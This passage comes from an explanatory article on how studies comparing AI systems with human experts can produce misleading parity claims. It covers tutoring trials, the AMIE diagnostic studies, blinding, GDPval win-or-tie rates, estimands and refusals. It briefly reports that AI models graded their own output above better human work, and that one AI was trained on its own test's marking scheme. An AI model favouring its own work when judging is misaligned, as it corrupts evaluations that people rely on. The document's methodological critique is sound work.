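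Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December. Larger trials are feasible, since *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) used the same maths test in a trial of an adaptive tutoring program with 10,369 pupils at 63 schools. Eedi has another trial running until June 2027. According to its registration, *Bridging the Gap*, a live human tutor joins whenever a student asks for help, so the results will apply to the AI and human tutors together, not to the AI tutor alone.

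### Pupils who never log in

A study can also find no difference because too few people used what it was testing. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American elementary-school pupils. In each trial, one group used the tutor alone and the other used it with a human helper, who encouraged the pupils but didn't teach them to read.

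In the groups that worked alone, 39% of the pupils in one district and 47% in the other never opened the program, although their schools had set aside time for it. Average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second. The program's maker says pupils typically begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week. The human helpers raised weekly use by about one minute in the first district and four in the second, and reading scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

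This result doesn't show that children learn to read as well with AI alone as with AI and a human helper. The helpers added about 22 minutes of reading practice over the whole study in the first district and about 98 minutes in the second, and neither arrangement delivered enough practice to test which is better. Robinson and colleagues rightly draw conclusions about use and not about teaching.

Low use can also mislead in the other direction. In Oreopoulos and Low's two-year trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee, randomly chosen year groups did remedial maths practice on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while the other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, often with other software. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor, based on earlier research.

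The trial shows that making Khanmigo available in this way did little beyond what ordinary practice software does. It provides much less evidence about whether students who talk to an AI tutor learn from it, because the students seldom discussed mathematics with Khanmigo. Although 96% of them tried it at least once, the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

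If the claim is about what happens when a school buys the program, low use is part of the result, since pupils at other schools will probably ignore it too. A human tutor who sits down beside a pupil and asks how the homework is going has an advantage over a chat window that the pupil can ignore, and a fair comparison of services should include it. But if pupils in both groups do almost nothing, a tie isn't informative, whether or not low use counts as part of the result.

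### Tests that are too easy or too short

When a diagnostic study misses a real difference between readers, the usual cause is that its cases are too easy. Suppose that 90 scans out of 100 are so clear that anyone with basic training reads them correctly, and that an expert gets eight of the ten difficult ones right while a novice gets four. The expert scores 98% and the novice 94%, a gap of four points. With a large enough sample of the same mix, the novice would pass as non-inferior to the expert at a five-point margin.

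Researchers can fix this by using more of the difficult cases. Similarly, the EMA in principle lets sponsors of equivalence trials study a narrower group of patients than will take the drug, chosen because a difference would be easier to see in them. An AI study that uses more difficult cases should also report results on an ordinary mix, because a ten-point gap on difficult scans might be only one point in routine work.

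Short studies are a common problem in education. Even an excellent teacher may not change much in 20 minutes, so a short study can make almost any two kinds of help look equally good. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800 on AI in schools. Much of that research used constrained conditions, such as a single 20-minute experiment, and measured short-term outcomes. The November update (Stanford SCALE Initiative, 2026) covers 52 papers.

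A University of Cambridge study, described in a Chinese news report (东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, 2026), shows how a third group guards against this. The researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher working one to one, or a web search engine with its AI features turned off. The students did two 20-minute rounds of difficult maths problems, and the group with teachers solved the most.

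Afterwards, 5.8% of students with a teacher reported feeling stressed, compared with 19.2% with the AI tutor and 32% with the search engine. These figures fit counts of 3 out of 52, 10 out of 52 and 16 out of 50. On those counts, the interval for the gap between the teacher and the search engine runs from about 12 to 41 points, so this outcome could distinguish good help from weak help. The AI did worse than the teacher on it.

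The three groups did not differ significantly in how willing students were to take on hard problems afterwards, which depended mainly on how much they had liked hard problems to begin with. With only the AI and teacher groups, the researchers could have reported that AI tutors match teachers at encouraging this willingness. But by the same reasoning, the third group's search engine matches teachers too. Perhaps forty minutes of help doesn't change this attitude, or perhaps the measure can't detect the change. Either way, the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that AI tutors match teachers.

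A study can also miss harm to learning if it tests people only while they still have the AI. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. Students whose version gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. Practice scores alone would have made the unrestricted version look like a good tutor.

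More researchers now include a later test. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) reports a trial in which more than 6,000 middle-school students had either AI help or only conventional practice software, and all took a test a week later. A trial planned for 2027, announced in the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*, will compare guided AI, standard AI and revision without AI, with an unaided test one or two weeks later. This trial has no group with a human tutor, so it can show whether AI helps, but not whether AI matches an expert.

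### Checks that researchers can build in

A minimal-help group is the most direct check, and the LearnLM trial and its successor both have one. Tasks like reading a scan or a contract have no equivalent of "no help", but a group of novices can serve as the check instead. If the experts don't clearly beat the novices, a tie between the AI and the experts shows very little. Arbel and Hoffman's contract study included members of the public, and the lawyers and judges beat them by only four points.

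Researchers can also include a deliberately weaker system in the study. A team that has an AI's answers on 2,000 old scans can easily make one by copying the answers and replacing a random tenth of the correct ones with wrong ones. If the AI and the experts are both right 90% of the time, the copy is right 81% of the time. Analysed in the same way as the original, the copy should show a shortfall with an interval of roughly −11 to −7 points, which clearly fails at a five-point margin. If the copy passes, something in the study is masking shortfalls, such as a margin that is too wide or a fault that mixes up the records. When people grade the answers, the check also shows whether careless grading hides the difference. Random mistakes are easier to notice than the plausible ones a real AI makes, so an older or smaller model is a more realistic weak competitor.

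None of the tutoring trials included a weak AI specifically to check that the study could detect it, though several studies have come close. Kljajic and colleagues used simulated non-experts to check which statistical tests would wrongly pass them, not to check a particular trial. The final exam in Bastani's experiment showed that the unrestricted chatbot was a weak tutor, but the experiment was about the harm the chatbot might do.

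The LearnLM trial would have benefited from seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers plant to see how many the reviewers find. The researchers reported five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%, but they got this figure by asking teachers to look through only the drafts that supervisors had edited or rewritten. This review could not have found mistakes in the 2,691 drafts that supervisors approved. If the researchers had put 50 wrong drafts into practice sessions with no students present, they would know roughly what share the supervisors catch. If the supervisors had caught 40 of the 50, the five reported errors would suggest a true total of about six. If they had caught only ten, the true total would be about 25.

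## Blinding and expert grading

Planted mistakes show how closely graders read, but not whether they mark work differently because they know a machine wrote it. Researchers guard against that bias by blinding, which means keeping participants or graders from knowing whether the AI or a human did the work. Drug researchers can often blind everyone, because a dummy tablet looks like a real one. If one drug is a tablet and the other an injection, each patient can get a tablet and an injection, one of them fake. Researchers who compare an AI with an expert rarely have such convenient substitutes, and usually blind only some of the people involved.

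| Who does not know the source | What this prevents | How feasible it is in AI studies |
|---|---|---|
| Participant (patient, pupil, client) | Hopes or suspicions about machines affect how people behave and how they rate the service | Only if the human and the AI use the same channel, such as text chat |
| Provider (the expert) | Experts try harder, or give up, because they are competing with a machine | Researchers can avoid mentioning the comparison |
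| Grader | Marks reflect the reputation of the source | Researchers can remove labels easily, but style is harder to remove |
| Analyst | Choices about exclusions and methods favour one side | Easy, by calling the groups A and B until the analysis is finished |

Some drug trials, such as those with an untreated group, can't blind patients. For these trials, ICH's E10 guideline, which FDA publishes in the United States, recommends that the people who judge outcomes and decide whom to include in the analysis not know which group each patient was in. An AI study can nearly always take both precautions, even if it can't blind its participants.

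### Why blinding protects less against a false tie

In a superiority trial, blinding stops a grader who hopes the new drug will prove better from favouring the patients who received it. But in a non-inferiority trial, a grader who hopes the two groups will look alike can make that happen by giving everyone similar marks, even without knowing who received what.

E10 explains that doctors and patients in a non-inferiority trial know everybody is receiving an active drug, even if they don't know which one. Where the judgement is partly subjective, as with antidepressants, they may count borderline cases as successes, which narrows the gap between the drugs. E10 lists this among the threats to assay sensitivity and gives the example of a doctor who tends to read blood pressure as back to normal because every patient may be on a working drug.

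Suppose blinded graders mark 1,000 expert answers and 1,000 AI answers as acceptable or not. Of the expert answers, 80% are clearly acceptable, 15% are borderline and 5% are bad. Of the AI answers, 70% are clearly acceptable, 24% are borderline and 6% are bad. Graders who fail the borderline answers find a ten-point gap, 80% against 70%. Graders who assume that every answer comes from a competent source, and pass the borderline ones, find a one-point gap, 95% against 94%. With a five-point margin, the AI then counts as matching the experts, even though no grader knew or guessed who had written any answer.

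Blinding stops graders from favouring one side, but a parity claim also needs graders who can tell good work from mediocre work. Researchers can define in advance what counts as a failure, and mix in some weak answers without telling graders how many, so that they have a reason to look for faults.

### AMIE and the cost of a text chat

Conversations between doctors and patients are hard to blind, because the patient, the doctor and the grader can all tell who is talking. Google has studied them more than most groups have, using AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that interviews patients, suggests diagnoses and proposes treatment.

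Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, compared the AI system AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 invented cases. Trained actors playing the patients consulted both AMIE and a physician on each case by text chat, in random order. The text format allowed the researchers to run the study double-blind. The actors rated the conversations, and three specialist physicians rated each case. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and it scored significantly higher on 30 of the specialists' 32 ratings and 25 of the actors' 26.

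The paper describes AMIE as non-inferior on the other three ratings, but its tests only failed to find a difference, which does not establish non-inferiority. One of the three ratings, on acknowledging mistakes, was based on only 46 cases. A later Google paper, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), repeats the wording, crediting AMIE with "non-inferior or superior performance" in the earlier studies.

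Text chat made blinding possible, but it also handicapped the physicians, who normally see or hear their patients and had only two practice sessions with the chat system. Tu and colleagues say the study should not be taken as representative of ordinary telemedicine.

The blinding was probably imperfect too. AMIE's answers were longer and more structured than the physicians', and it listed ten possible diagnoses for each case, while the physicians listed 5.36 on average. Specialists might have learned to tell the two apart after a few cases, and even those who didn't might have taken the longer answers as a sign of greater care. Tu and colleagues make a similar point about AMIE's high marks for empathy.

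The diagnostic result is less open to this problem because each case had a known answer. AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate when it worked from transcripts of the physicians' conversations as when it worked from its own. An automated grader produced this comparison, so a sympathetic tone would not have affected the result. The comparison suggests that AMIE was no better than the physicians at questioning patients but was better at interpreting their answers.

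### The same system by video

Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, removed much of the handicap. Ten physicians and a new version of AMIE each held 100 video consultations with actors, and AMIE also did the same cases by text. AMIE had no face on the screen, so the researchers asked the physicians to turn their cameras off. Another 20 physicians graded the recordings, the transcripts and a questionnaire that AMIE or the physician filled out after each consultation.

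| Outcome | AMIE by video | Physicians by video |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a checklist written for each case | 83% | 68% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist points for observing and examining the patient | 74% | 47% |
| Average length of consultation | 8.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

All the score differences are significant except the one for the top three diagnoses. Text chat therefore can't fully explain AMIE's earlier lead, although this version also ran on newer models. AMIE's text version scored 75% on the checklists, above the physicians on video.

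The more realistic format weakened the blinding somewhat. Graders noted that AMIE sometimes fell silent while it processed what the patient had said, and such pauses probably let a grader tell which consultations involved a machine. Turning the cameras off made the AMIE and physician consultations more alike, but it took away part of how physicians build rapport. The actors slightly preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership, though the difference was not significant. In Google's announcement, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, Palepu and Schaekermann (2026) write that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the physicians.

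The largest gap, on physical examination, depends partly on which actions earned points on the checklist. AMIE regularly asked patients to press on their abdomen or move a sore joint, while the physicians relied more on questions. Nagda and colleagues say further research should establish whether those extra manoeuvres are clinically necessary. If many are not, the checklist gave AMIE credit for unnecessary examinations, which better blinding would not have prevented.

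### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE in a Boston clinic. One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment first described their problem to AMIE by text, while a physician watched who could stop the conversation, though none needed to. The patients then saw their own clinician, and the researchers analysed the 98 who kept the appointment. Every patient knew that AMIE was a machine, and the study had no comparison group without it.

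Eight weeks later, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. That diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75%, and among its first seven in 90%.

The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with the clinicians', and took more trouble over blinding than most studies do:

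1. They cut the two lists of diagnoses for each patient to the same length, because AMIE's tended to be longer.
2. They had a language model rewrite both treatment plans in one template, with headings for tests, treatment and follow-up.
3. They checked 270 rewritten outputs by hand to make sure that the meaning had survived.
4. Three physicians graded each case, in random order, without labels.
5. The graders then guessed which output came from AMIE.

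Graders guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, with a 95% interval from 49% to 69%. The interval includes 50%, but a result that isn't significantly different from chance doesn't show that the blinding worked. If graders either recognised the source or guessed at random, 59% means that they recognised it in about 18% of cases, and the upper limit of 69% means 38%. The study shows that the blinding was fairly good, but can't rule out that graders recognised the source in a third of cases. Some of the eight graders also had some idea of AMIE's style because they had watched patients chat with it, though never a patient whose case they later graded.

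The graders found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the treatment plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and better value for money. The paper concludes that overall quality was similar. But it sets no margin for how large a difference would still count as similar, and with 98 patients a moderate shortfall could easily go undetected.

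The design favours a finding of similarity because the clinicians had access to AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. In 57% of the 44 surveys completed by clinicians who had read them, the clinician said this had definitely or probably changed what they did. The graders were therefore partly comparing AMIE with clinicians it had influenced.

Blinding also narrowed the gap between AMIE's scores and the physicians'. When researchers shorten AMIE's list, they remove any benefit or harm from its extra diagnoses. When a language model rewrites both plans in the same template, it may tidy a hurried note or smooth over an odd recommendation. Like careless grading, this makes parity easier to claim. Researchers can check for the effect by having some graders mark the originals and seeing whether the gap changes.

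The reference standard may have favoured both AMIE and the clinicians. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it depended on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the other 46. However, AMIE had only a typed conversation to work from, while the clinicians could talk to the patient and order tests.

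A randomised trial would settle more questions. Google's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. The trial was still under way in August 2026. Patients in such a trial will probably know whether they are dealing with an AI, so the most useful outcomes will be those their opinions can't easily affect, such as whether the diagnosis was correct.

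In Google Research's *SymptomAI* study, 13,917 people each discussed their symptoms with one of five AI agents. Because everyone was talking to a machine, attitudes to machines could not explain differences between the groups. For the same reason, those differences can't show how an AI interviewer compares with a human one.

### Graders who knew, and graders who didn't

Two studies from 2026 show how much blinding adds to a comparison and which problems it leaves unsolved. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026) compared two discharge reports for each of 120 patients from a Spanish hospital, one written by the doctor and one drafted by an AI system from the same records. Ten family doctors from outside the hospital each graded the reports for 12 patients. Every report was labelled with its source,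 so the graders were not blinded.

The AI's reports averaged 8.14 out of 10 and the doctors' 7.30. The median was 8 for both, but 75.0% of the AI's reports scored 8 or more, compared with 51.2% of the doctors'. Only 3.3% of the AI's reports scored 5 or less, compared with 9.9% of the doctors'. Doctors did better on allergies. The AI tended to use a stock phrase that did not make clear whether anyone had checked for them, which is a serious fault because other doctors will use these reports to prescribe drugs.

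Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues acknowledge that they could have hidden which reports were the AI's, and that this would have made the comparison stronger. They suspect that graders tend to score AI work higher when they know its origin. Three of the ten graders preferred the doctors' reports and seven preferred the AI's, by 0.42 to 2.92 points. Because only one person graded each case, we can't tell how much of this is due to the reports and how much to the graders. The paper also cites earlier blinded work in which graders liked AI and human discharge summaries about equally, but found the AI's less complete and more prone to error.

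Removing the labels would not have been enough to blind the graders. They complained of unexplained acronyms, typing errors and a mixture of Catalan and Spanish in the doctors' reports, any of which would have suggested a human author. Researchers could correct the spelling before grading, but then the graders would be judging something better than what the hospital sends out. Graders should see the errors if they are judging the reports as documents, but not if they are judging only the medical content.

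Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, kept their graders blind. Seventeen audiologists held text consultations with an AI-simulated patient, and the AI audiologist held consultations on the same cases. The human audiologists knew that the research concerned AI but not that it would compare them with one. Four audiologists graded the transcripts, with two grading each one. Some graders had also held consultations for the study, but none graded their own. The researchers removed identifying details, standardised the formatting, never showed a grader the two versions of a case one after the other, and did not tell graders what share of the transcripts came from the AI.

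The AI scored higher on all 58 cases, averaging 4.30 out of 5 against 2.96, and significantly higher on 20 of the 21 items in the marking scheme. On the remaining item, the absence of invented facts, the difference was 0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.10. Li and colleagues warn against reading this as equivalence.

Some clues to the source must have survived the blinding. The AI's largest lead was on practical help such as written plans for patients, which a person needs much longer to type than a language model does. The paper's account of the blinding doesn't mention asking graders to guess the source, so there is no figure to compare with the 59% from Boston. All four graders preferred the AI, by margins ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points.

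A bigger problem is that the AI had trained on the marking scheme. During development, an automated grader scored its practice consultations on the same 21 items, and the system turned the feedback into 19 written rules. The researchers did not give the human audiologists the scheme for their consultations. Blinding can't correct for this, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

They also identify rules that clinicians would need to revise before anyone used the system. One rule discourages sending a patient back urgently once a specialist has looked at a sudden symptom, even if the patient gets worse. Yet both graders failed 17 of the human consultations on appropriate escalation, and only one of the AI's. The test cases may not have included a patient for whom the rule was dangerous.

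The blinded study gives much better evidence that graders preferred the AI's work for its content, but it covers only typed consultations with simulated patients, marked using a scheme the AI had practised on. The Spanish study used real patients' records and the hospital's ordinary reports, but its labels make the size of the AI's lead uncertain.

### Fifty per cent wins or ties

Where there is no answer key, researchers often ask graders to compare two pieces of work and choose the better one. A well-known example is OpenAI's GDPval (2025), which covers 44 occupations with tasks such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and did the work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human's work with the AI's, without being told which was which, and rated the AI's as better, as good or worse.

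OpenAI's headline figure is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders rate the AI's work as at least as good as the expert's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, at 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

An AI can reach a 50% win-or-tie rate while losing to experts more often than it beats them, although many readers take 50% as the point at which AI matches the experts. For example, an AI that wins 20 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 50 has a win-or-tie rate of 50%, while the experts' rate is 80%.

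All of the following results give a win-or-tie rate of exactly 50%:

| AI wins | Ties | AI loses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | −10 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | −30 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | −50 |

The rule "at least 50% wins or ties" therefore contains a hidden margin: the AI can pass even if its losses exceed its wins by as much as the share of ties. This margin isn't based on what clients could tolerate, and it isn't fixed in advance, because it depends on how often graders say "about the same". Graders who are lazy, rushed or convinced that there is no difference make it wider. If they called every comparison a tie, the AI would score 100%.

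With *W*, *T* and *L* for the shares of wins, ties and losses, the AI wins as often as it loses when

$$W + T = 50\% + \frac{T}{2}$$

If 30% of comparisons are ties, the AI needs a win-or-tie rate of 65% to win as often as it loses. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it lost more often than it won however many ties there were. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1%, so it won more often than it lost unless ties made up more than about 42%. GPT-5.4 had a win-or-tie rate of 83.0%, so it won more often than it lost unless ties made up more than 66%. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 results are strong evidence that graders usually liked the AI's work at least as much as the expert's. The unknown share of ties matters most for win-or-tie rates near 50%.

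Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting wins, ties and losses separately and setting a margin on wins minus losses beforehand. Li and colleagues come close to this when they compare each grader's marks for the two versions of a case. The AI won 107 comparisons, tied 3 and lost 5. A study also needs enough comparisons. With 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's public set, and 30% ties, an AI that wins as often as it loses would have an interval of about 11 points on each side of zero, so it would fail at a margin of ten points.

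### What random verdicts do to the score

Even without ties, random verdicts pull the AI's win rate towards 50%. Suppose that the AI's work is truly better in a share *p* of comparisons, and that a share *r* of verdicts are no better than a coin toss. The observed win rate is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1 - r)\,p + \frac{r}{2}$$

If the AI's true win rate is 30% and half of the verdicts are random, the observed rate is 0.5 × 30% + 25% = 40%. This halves the AI's shortfall from 50%, from 20 points to 10. With enough tasks, the AI would pass a test that allowed a shortfall of 15 points. Grading more tasks in the same way doesn't help, because the estimate gets closer to 40%, not 30%.

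Random verdicts distort results more when ties count as successes. A grader who picks "better", "as good" or "worse" at random gives the AI a win or a tie two times out of three. If the true win-or-tie rate is 30% and half of the verdicts are random, careless grading alone raises the observed rate to about 48%, close to the level that many people treat as parity.

Having several people grade each comparison helps. In the coin-toss example, each grader picks the truly better work 75% of the time, and the observed win rate is 40%. A majority of three graders picks the better work 84% of the time, which lowers the observed win rate to about 36%. A majority of five lowers it to about 34%. Brodeur et al. and Tu et al. both used three graders per case and took the median.

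Researchers can estimate the noise from how often graders agree. If two graders each toss a coin for a share *r* of their verdicts, and otherwise both see which work is better, they agree in a proportion of cases equal to

$$\frac{1 + (1 - r)^2}{2}$$

OpenAI reported that GDPval's expert graders agreed 71% of the time. If graders had chosen between two options and disagreed only because some verdicts were random, about 35% of verdicts would have been random, and a true win rate of 30% would be measured as 37%. This is only a rough guide, because GDPval allowed ties and experts can disagree for good reasons. One lawyer may prefer a short memo and another a complete one, in which case there is no single true winner.

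### Marking against a fixed standard

Graders can also mark each piece of work against a written standard instead of comparing it with another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the study of AI and human peer reviews, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, important and supported by the evidence.

Marking each criterion separately revealed a difference that an overall preference would have hidden. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. On all three criteria together, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the best human 48.2%. An editor who can check each criticism might choose the AI, while an author who has to answer all of them might prefer the human.

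This method also reduces the influence of a review's length. It does not hide whether a criticism came from the AI or a human, because the AI's criticisms had a set layout, with a claim followed by quotations and comments, while the human ones were ordinary prose.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

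These results look much worse for AI than GDPval's, although the models are newer. The tasks differ, and so does the grading. GDPval graders compare two documents, so the AI can get credit for a flawed document if the grader calls a tie or finds the other one worse. Under a fixed standard, a flawed document fails regardless of how it compares with another. Grading against the fixed standard also showed a 17-point difference between two models that roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

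Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. Replacing expensive human graders with AI is therefore risky, because a model that grades its own work against an expert's may favour its own even when the work is unlabelled.

A fixed standard has a weakness when the claim is that AI falls short of experts, because employees don't always meet their employer's standard either, especially on a first attempt with no chance to ask questions. A model that scores 82% is close to employees who would average 85% under the same marking, but far behind employees who would average 98%. To measure the gap, researchers can mix unlabelled work from the employees and the AI and have the same people grade all of it. They can then report how far each falls below the standard, with a confidence interval for the difference between them.

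## Which cases and sessions are counted

Even fair grading covers only the cases that researchers give the graders. During a study, an AI may decline some cases, a supervisor may rewrite some of its answers, and experts in the comparison group may consult a chatbot. Researchers must decide how to count each of these cases, and their decision can change the result from a fail to a pass.

### Deciding what to estimate

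Drug regulators want sponsors to settle such matters before the trial by writing an estimand, an exact statement of what the trial is meant to estimate. According to FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), a supplement to ICH's E9 guideline, sponsors should specify the treatments, the population, the outcome for each person and the summary used to compare the groups. They also have to plan for intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and change what an outcome means or whether it exists, such as a patient stopping the drug, adding a second one or dying.

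An AI's refusal to read a scan is an intercurrent event rather than missing data, because the refusal is part of how the AI performs. Data are missing when, for example, a patient leaves the trial and nobody records the result.

Suppose that 2,000 pupils get an AI tutor, another 2,000 get a human tutor, and any pupil is ten points more likely to pass the final exam with the human. Three in ten of the AI group give up on the AI and switch to a human tutor. These are the weaker pupils, who would have passed 40% of the time with the AI and pass 50% of the time after switching. Nobody leaves the human group, where 70% pass. FDA describes several strategies for an event like switching, and each answers a different question:

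| Question | Strategy | AI group | Human group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do pupils do if the school offers the AI and lets them switch? | Treatment policy | 63.0% | 70.0% | −7.0 |
| How would they do if nobody could switch? | Hypothetical | 60.0% | 70.0% | −10.0 |
| How many pass with the tutor they were given? | Composite (switching counts as failure) | 48.0% | 70.0% | −22.0 |
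| How do the pupils who would stay with the AI do with each tutor? | Principal stratum | 68.6% | 78.6% | −10.0 |

A fifth strategy, "while on treatment", would use only results from before the switch, such as weekly quiz scores. A head teacher who plans to let pupils switch needs the first row, but a claim that the AI teaches as well as a human must be based on the second, because human tutors did part of the AI group's teaching in the first.

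### Everyone, or only those who followed the plan

Trials have traditionally used two analyses. The all-randomised analysis, also called intention-to-treat, counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. The per-protocol analysis counts only the people who followed the plan.

People who switch or take extra treatment make the groups look more alike in the all-randomised analysis, so relying on that analysis alone favours a claim of non-inferiority. In the tutoring example, switching shrinks a ten-point shortfall to seven. The EMEA's (now EMA's) *Points to Consider on Switching Between Superiority and Non-Inferiority* (2000) therefore gave the two analyses equal importance in non-inferiority trials and stated that they should lead to similar conclusions.

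The per-protocol analysis has a worse problem, because the people who follow the plan are rarely typical. In the example, it would drop the 600 pupils who switched and compare the remaining 1,400, who pass 68.6% of the time, with the whole human group, who pass 70% of the time. The interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to +1.7 points, so the AI meets a five-point margin. This result favors the AI, because it compares the AI's stronger pupils with the full range of pupils in the human group. If the strongest pupils had left instead, perhaps out of boredom, the bias would have gone against the AI.

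Both analyses understate the shortfall here, so agreement between them would not have been reassuring. EMA's draft says the analysis should typically include all randomised patients and that sponsors should generally avoid per-protocol sets as a default. FDA warns that per-protocol results can be severely biased and may not correspond to any estimand that matters.

EMA does not fully return to the all-randomised analysis, though. When patients switch to the other group's treatment, it does not want sponsors to use the treatment policy strategy, which ignores the switch. It also warns that extra medicines can hide a drug's inferiority if patients on that drug take more of them. A hypothetical strategy may then be better, but it requires assumptions about results that nobody observed.

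Researchers have followed the older advice unevenly. *Non-inferiority trials* (Rehal, Morris and colleagues, 2016) examined 168 trials in leading medical journals and found that 54% reported two analyses and 39% reported only one. It also found that guidelines define "per-protocol" differently, which leaves room for arbitrary exclusions.

The clinician–AI trial *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) shows why exclusions are risky. Physicians consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion, and six of the 70 did not strictly follow the instructions. The researchers kept these six, all of whom were in the group that consulted the AI second. Dropping them would have changed only that group.

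The labels on an analysis can also mislead. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without GPT-4o, which read their notes and flagged possible mistakes. According to the methods section, the intention-to-treat analysis included visits that broke the protocol, but the team had removed 254 such visits before running it. The per-protocol analysis left out only 33 more patients, so the two analyses unsurprisingly gave the same result.

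Losses to follow-up were also uneven, with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. The difference of 32 is nearly a third of the 102 treatment failures recorded in the AI group, so the missing outcomes could affect the result. EMA warns against filling in missing outcomes from the same distribution in both groups, because this makes the groups look more alike.

### Refusals and cases passed to a human

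Leaving out the cases an AI declines usually favours the AI, because it tends to decline the hard ones. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examines an online urgent care clinic where an AI questions patients by chat and suggests a diagnosis and treatment. K Health made the AI and funded the study. Physician graders rated the AI's advice as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' advice as optimal in 67.1%.

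Those figures cover 461 of 1,023 visits. The researchers kept only visits for five groups of symptoms on which earlier work had found the AI accurate, which removed 290 visits. They also removed 133 visits, 21% of those with complete records, in which the AI had withheld its full advice because it was unsure whether the patient needed an emergency department. If we count every withheld recommendation as less than optimal, the AI's rate falls to about 61%, below the physicians' 67.1%.

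This is the harshest way to count, since "consider an emergency department" may have been good advice, and the physicians would probably have done worse than usual on those patients too. The study supports the narrower claim that, for those symptoms and when the AI was confident, graders rated its advice as optimal more often than the physicians' advice. Even this claim calls for caution, because the graders knew which advice was the AI's.

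Whether to count cases with unreadable or incomplete inputs also depends on the claim. Zeltzer and colleagues left out 94 visits with incomplete records, 13 of them because the app or its questionnaire had failed to collect all the patient's answers. Leaving out those visits is reasonable if the claim is about the AI's judgement, but if it is about the service that patients use, a broken questionnaire is one of the service's failures.

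Cases that the AI passes to a human can make it look better than it is in two ways. Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are difficult, and that experts get 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the difficult ones right, or 90% overall. An AI that also gets 95% of the easy cases right passes the difficult ones to an expert. If only the cases it handled are counted, it scores 95% and appears to beat the experts by five points, although experts score the same on those cases. Counting every case gives the AI and the expert a combined score of 90%. That is a fair result for the service, but the AI working alone would score 84% if it got only 40% of the difficult cases right.

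### AI alone and AI under supervision

Suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time and that a supervisor catches and corrects 60% of its errors. With *a* for the AI's accuracy and *c* for the share of errors caught, the supervised accuracy is

$$S = a + (1 - a)\,c = 0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.60 = 0.92$$

The supervised system scores 92%, beating an expert who is right 90% of the time. That score doesn't measure the AI alone, which is right only 80% of the time. An AI that is right half the time would also reach 92% with a supervisor who caught 84% of its errors. If the expert had the same supervisor as the first AI, the expert would score 96%, so much of the system's apparent advantage comes from supervising only the AI.

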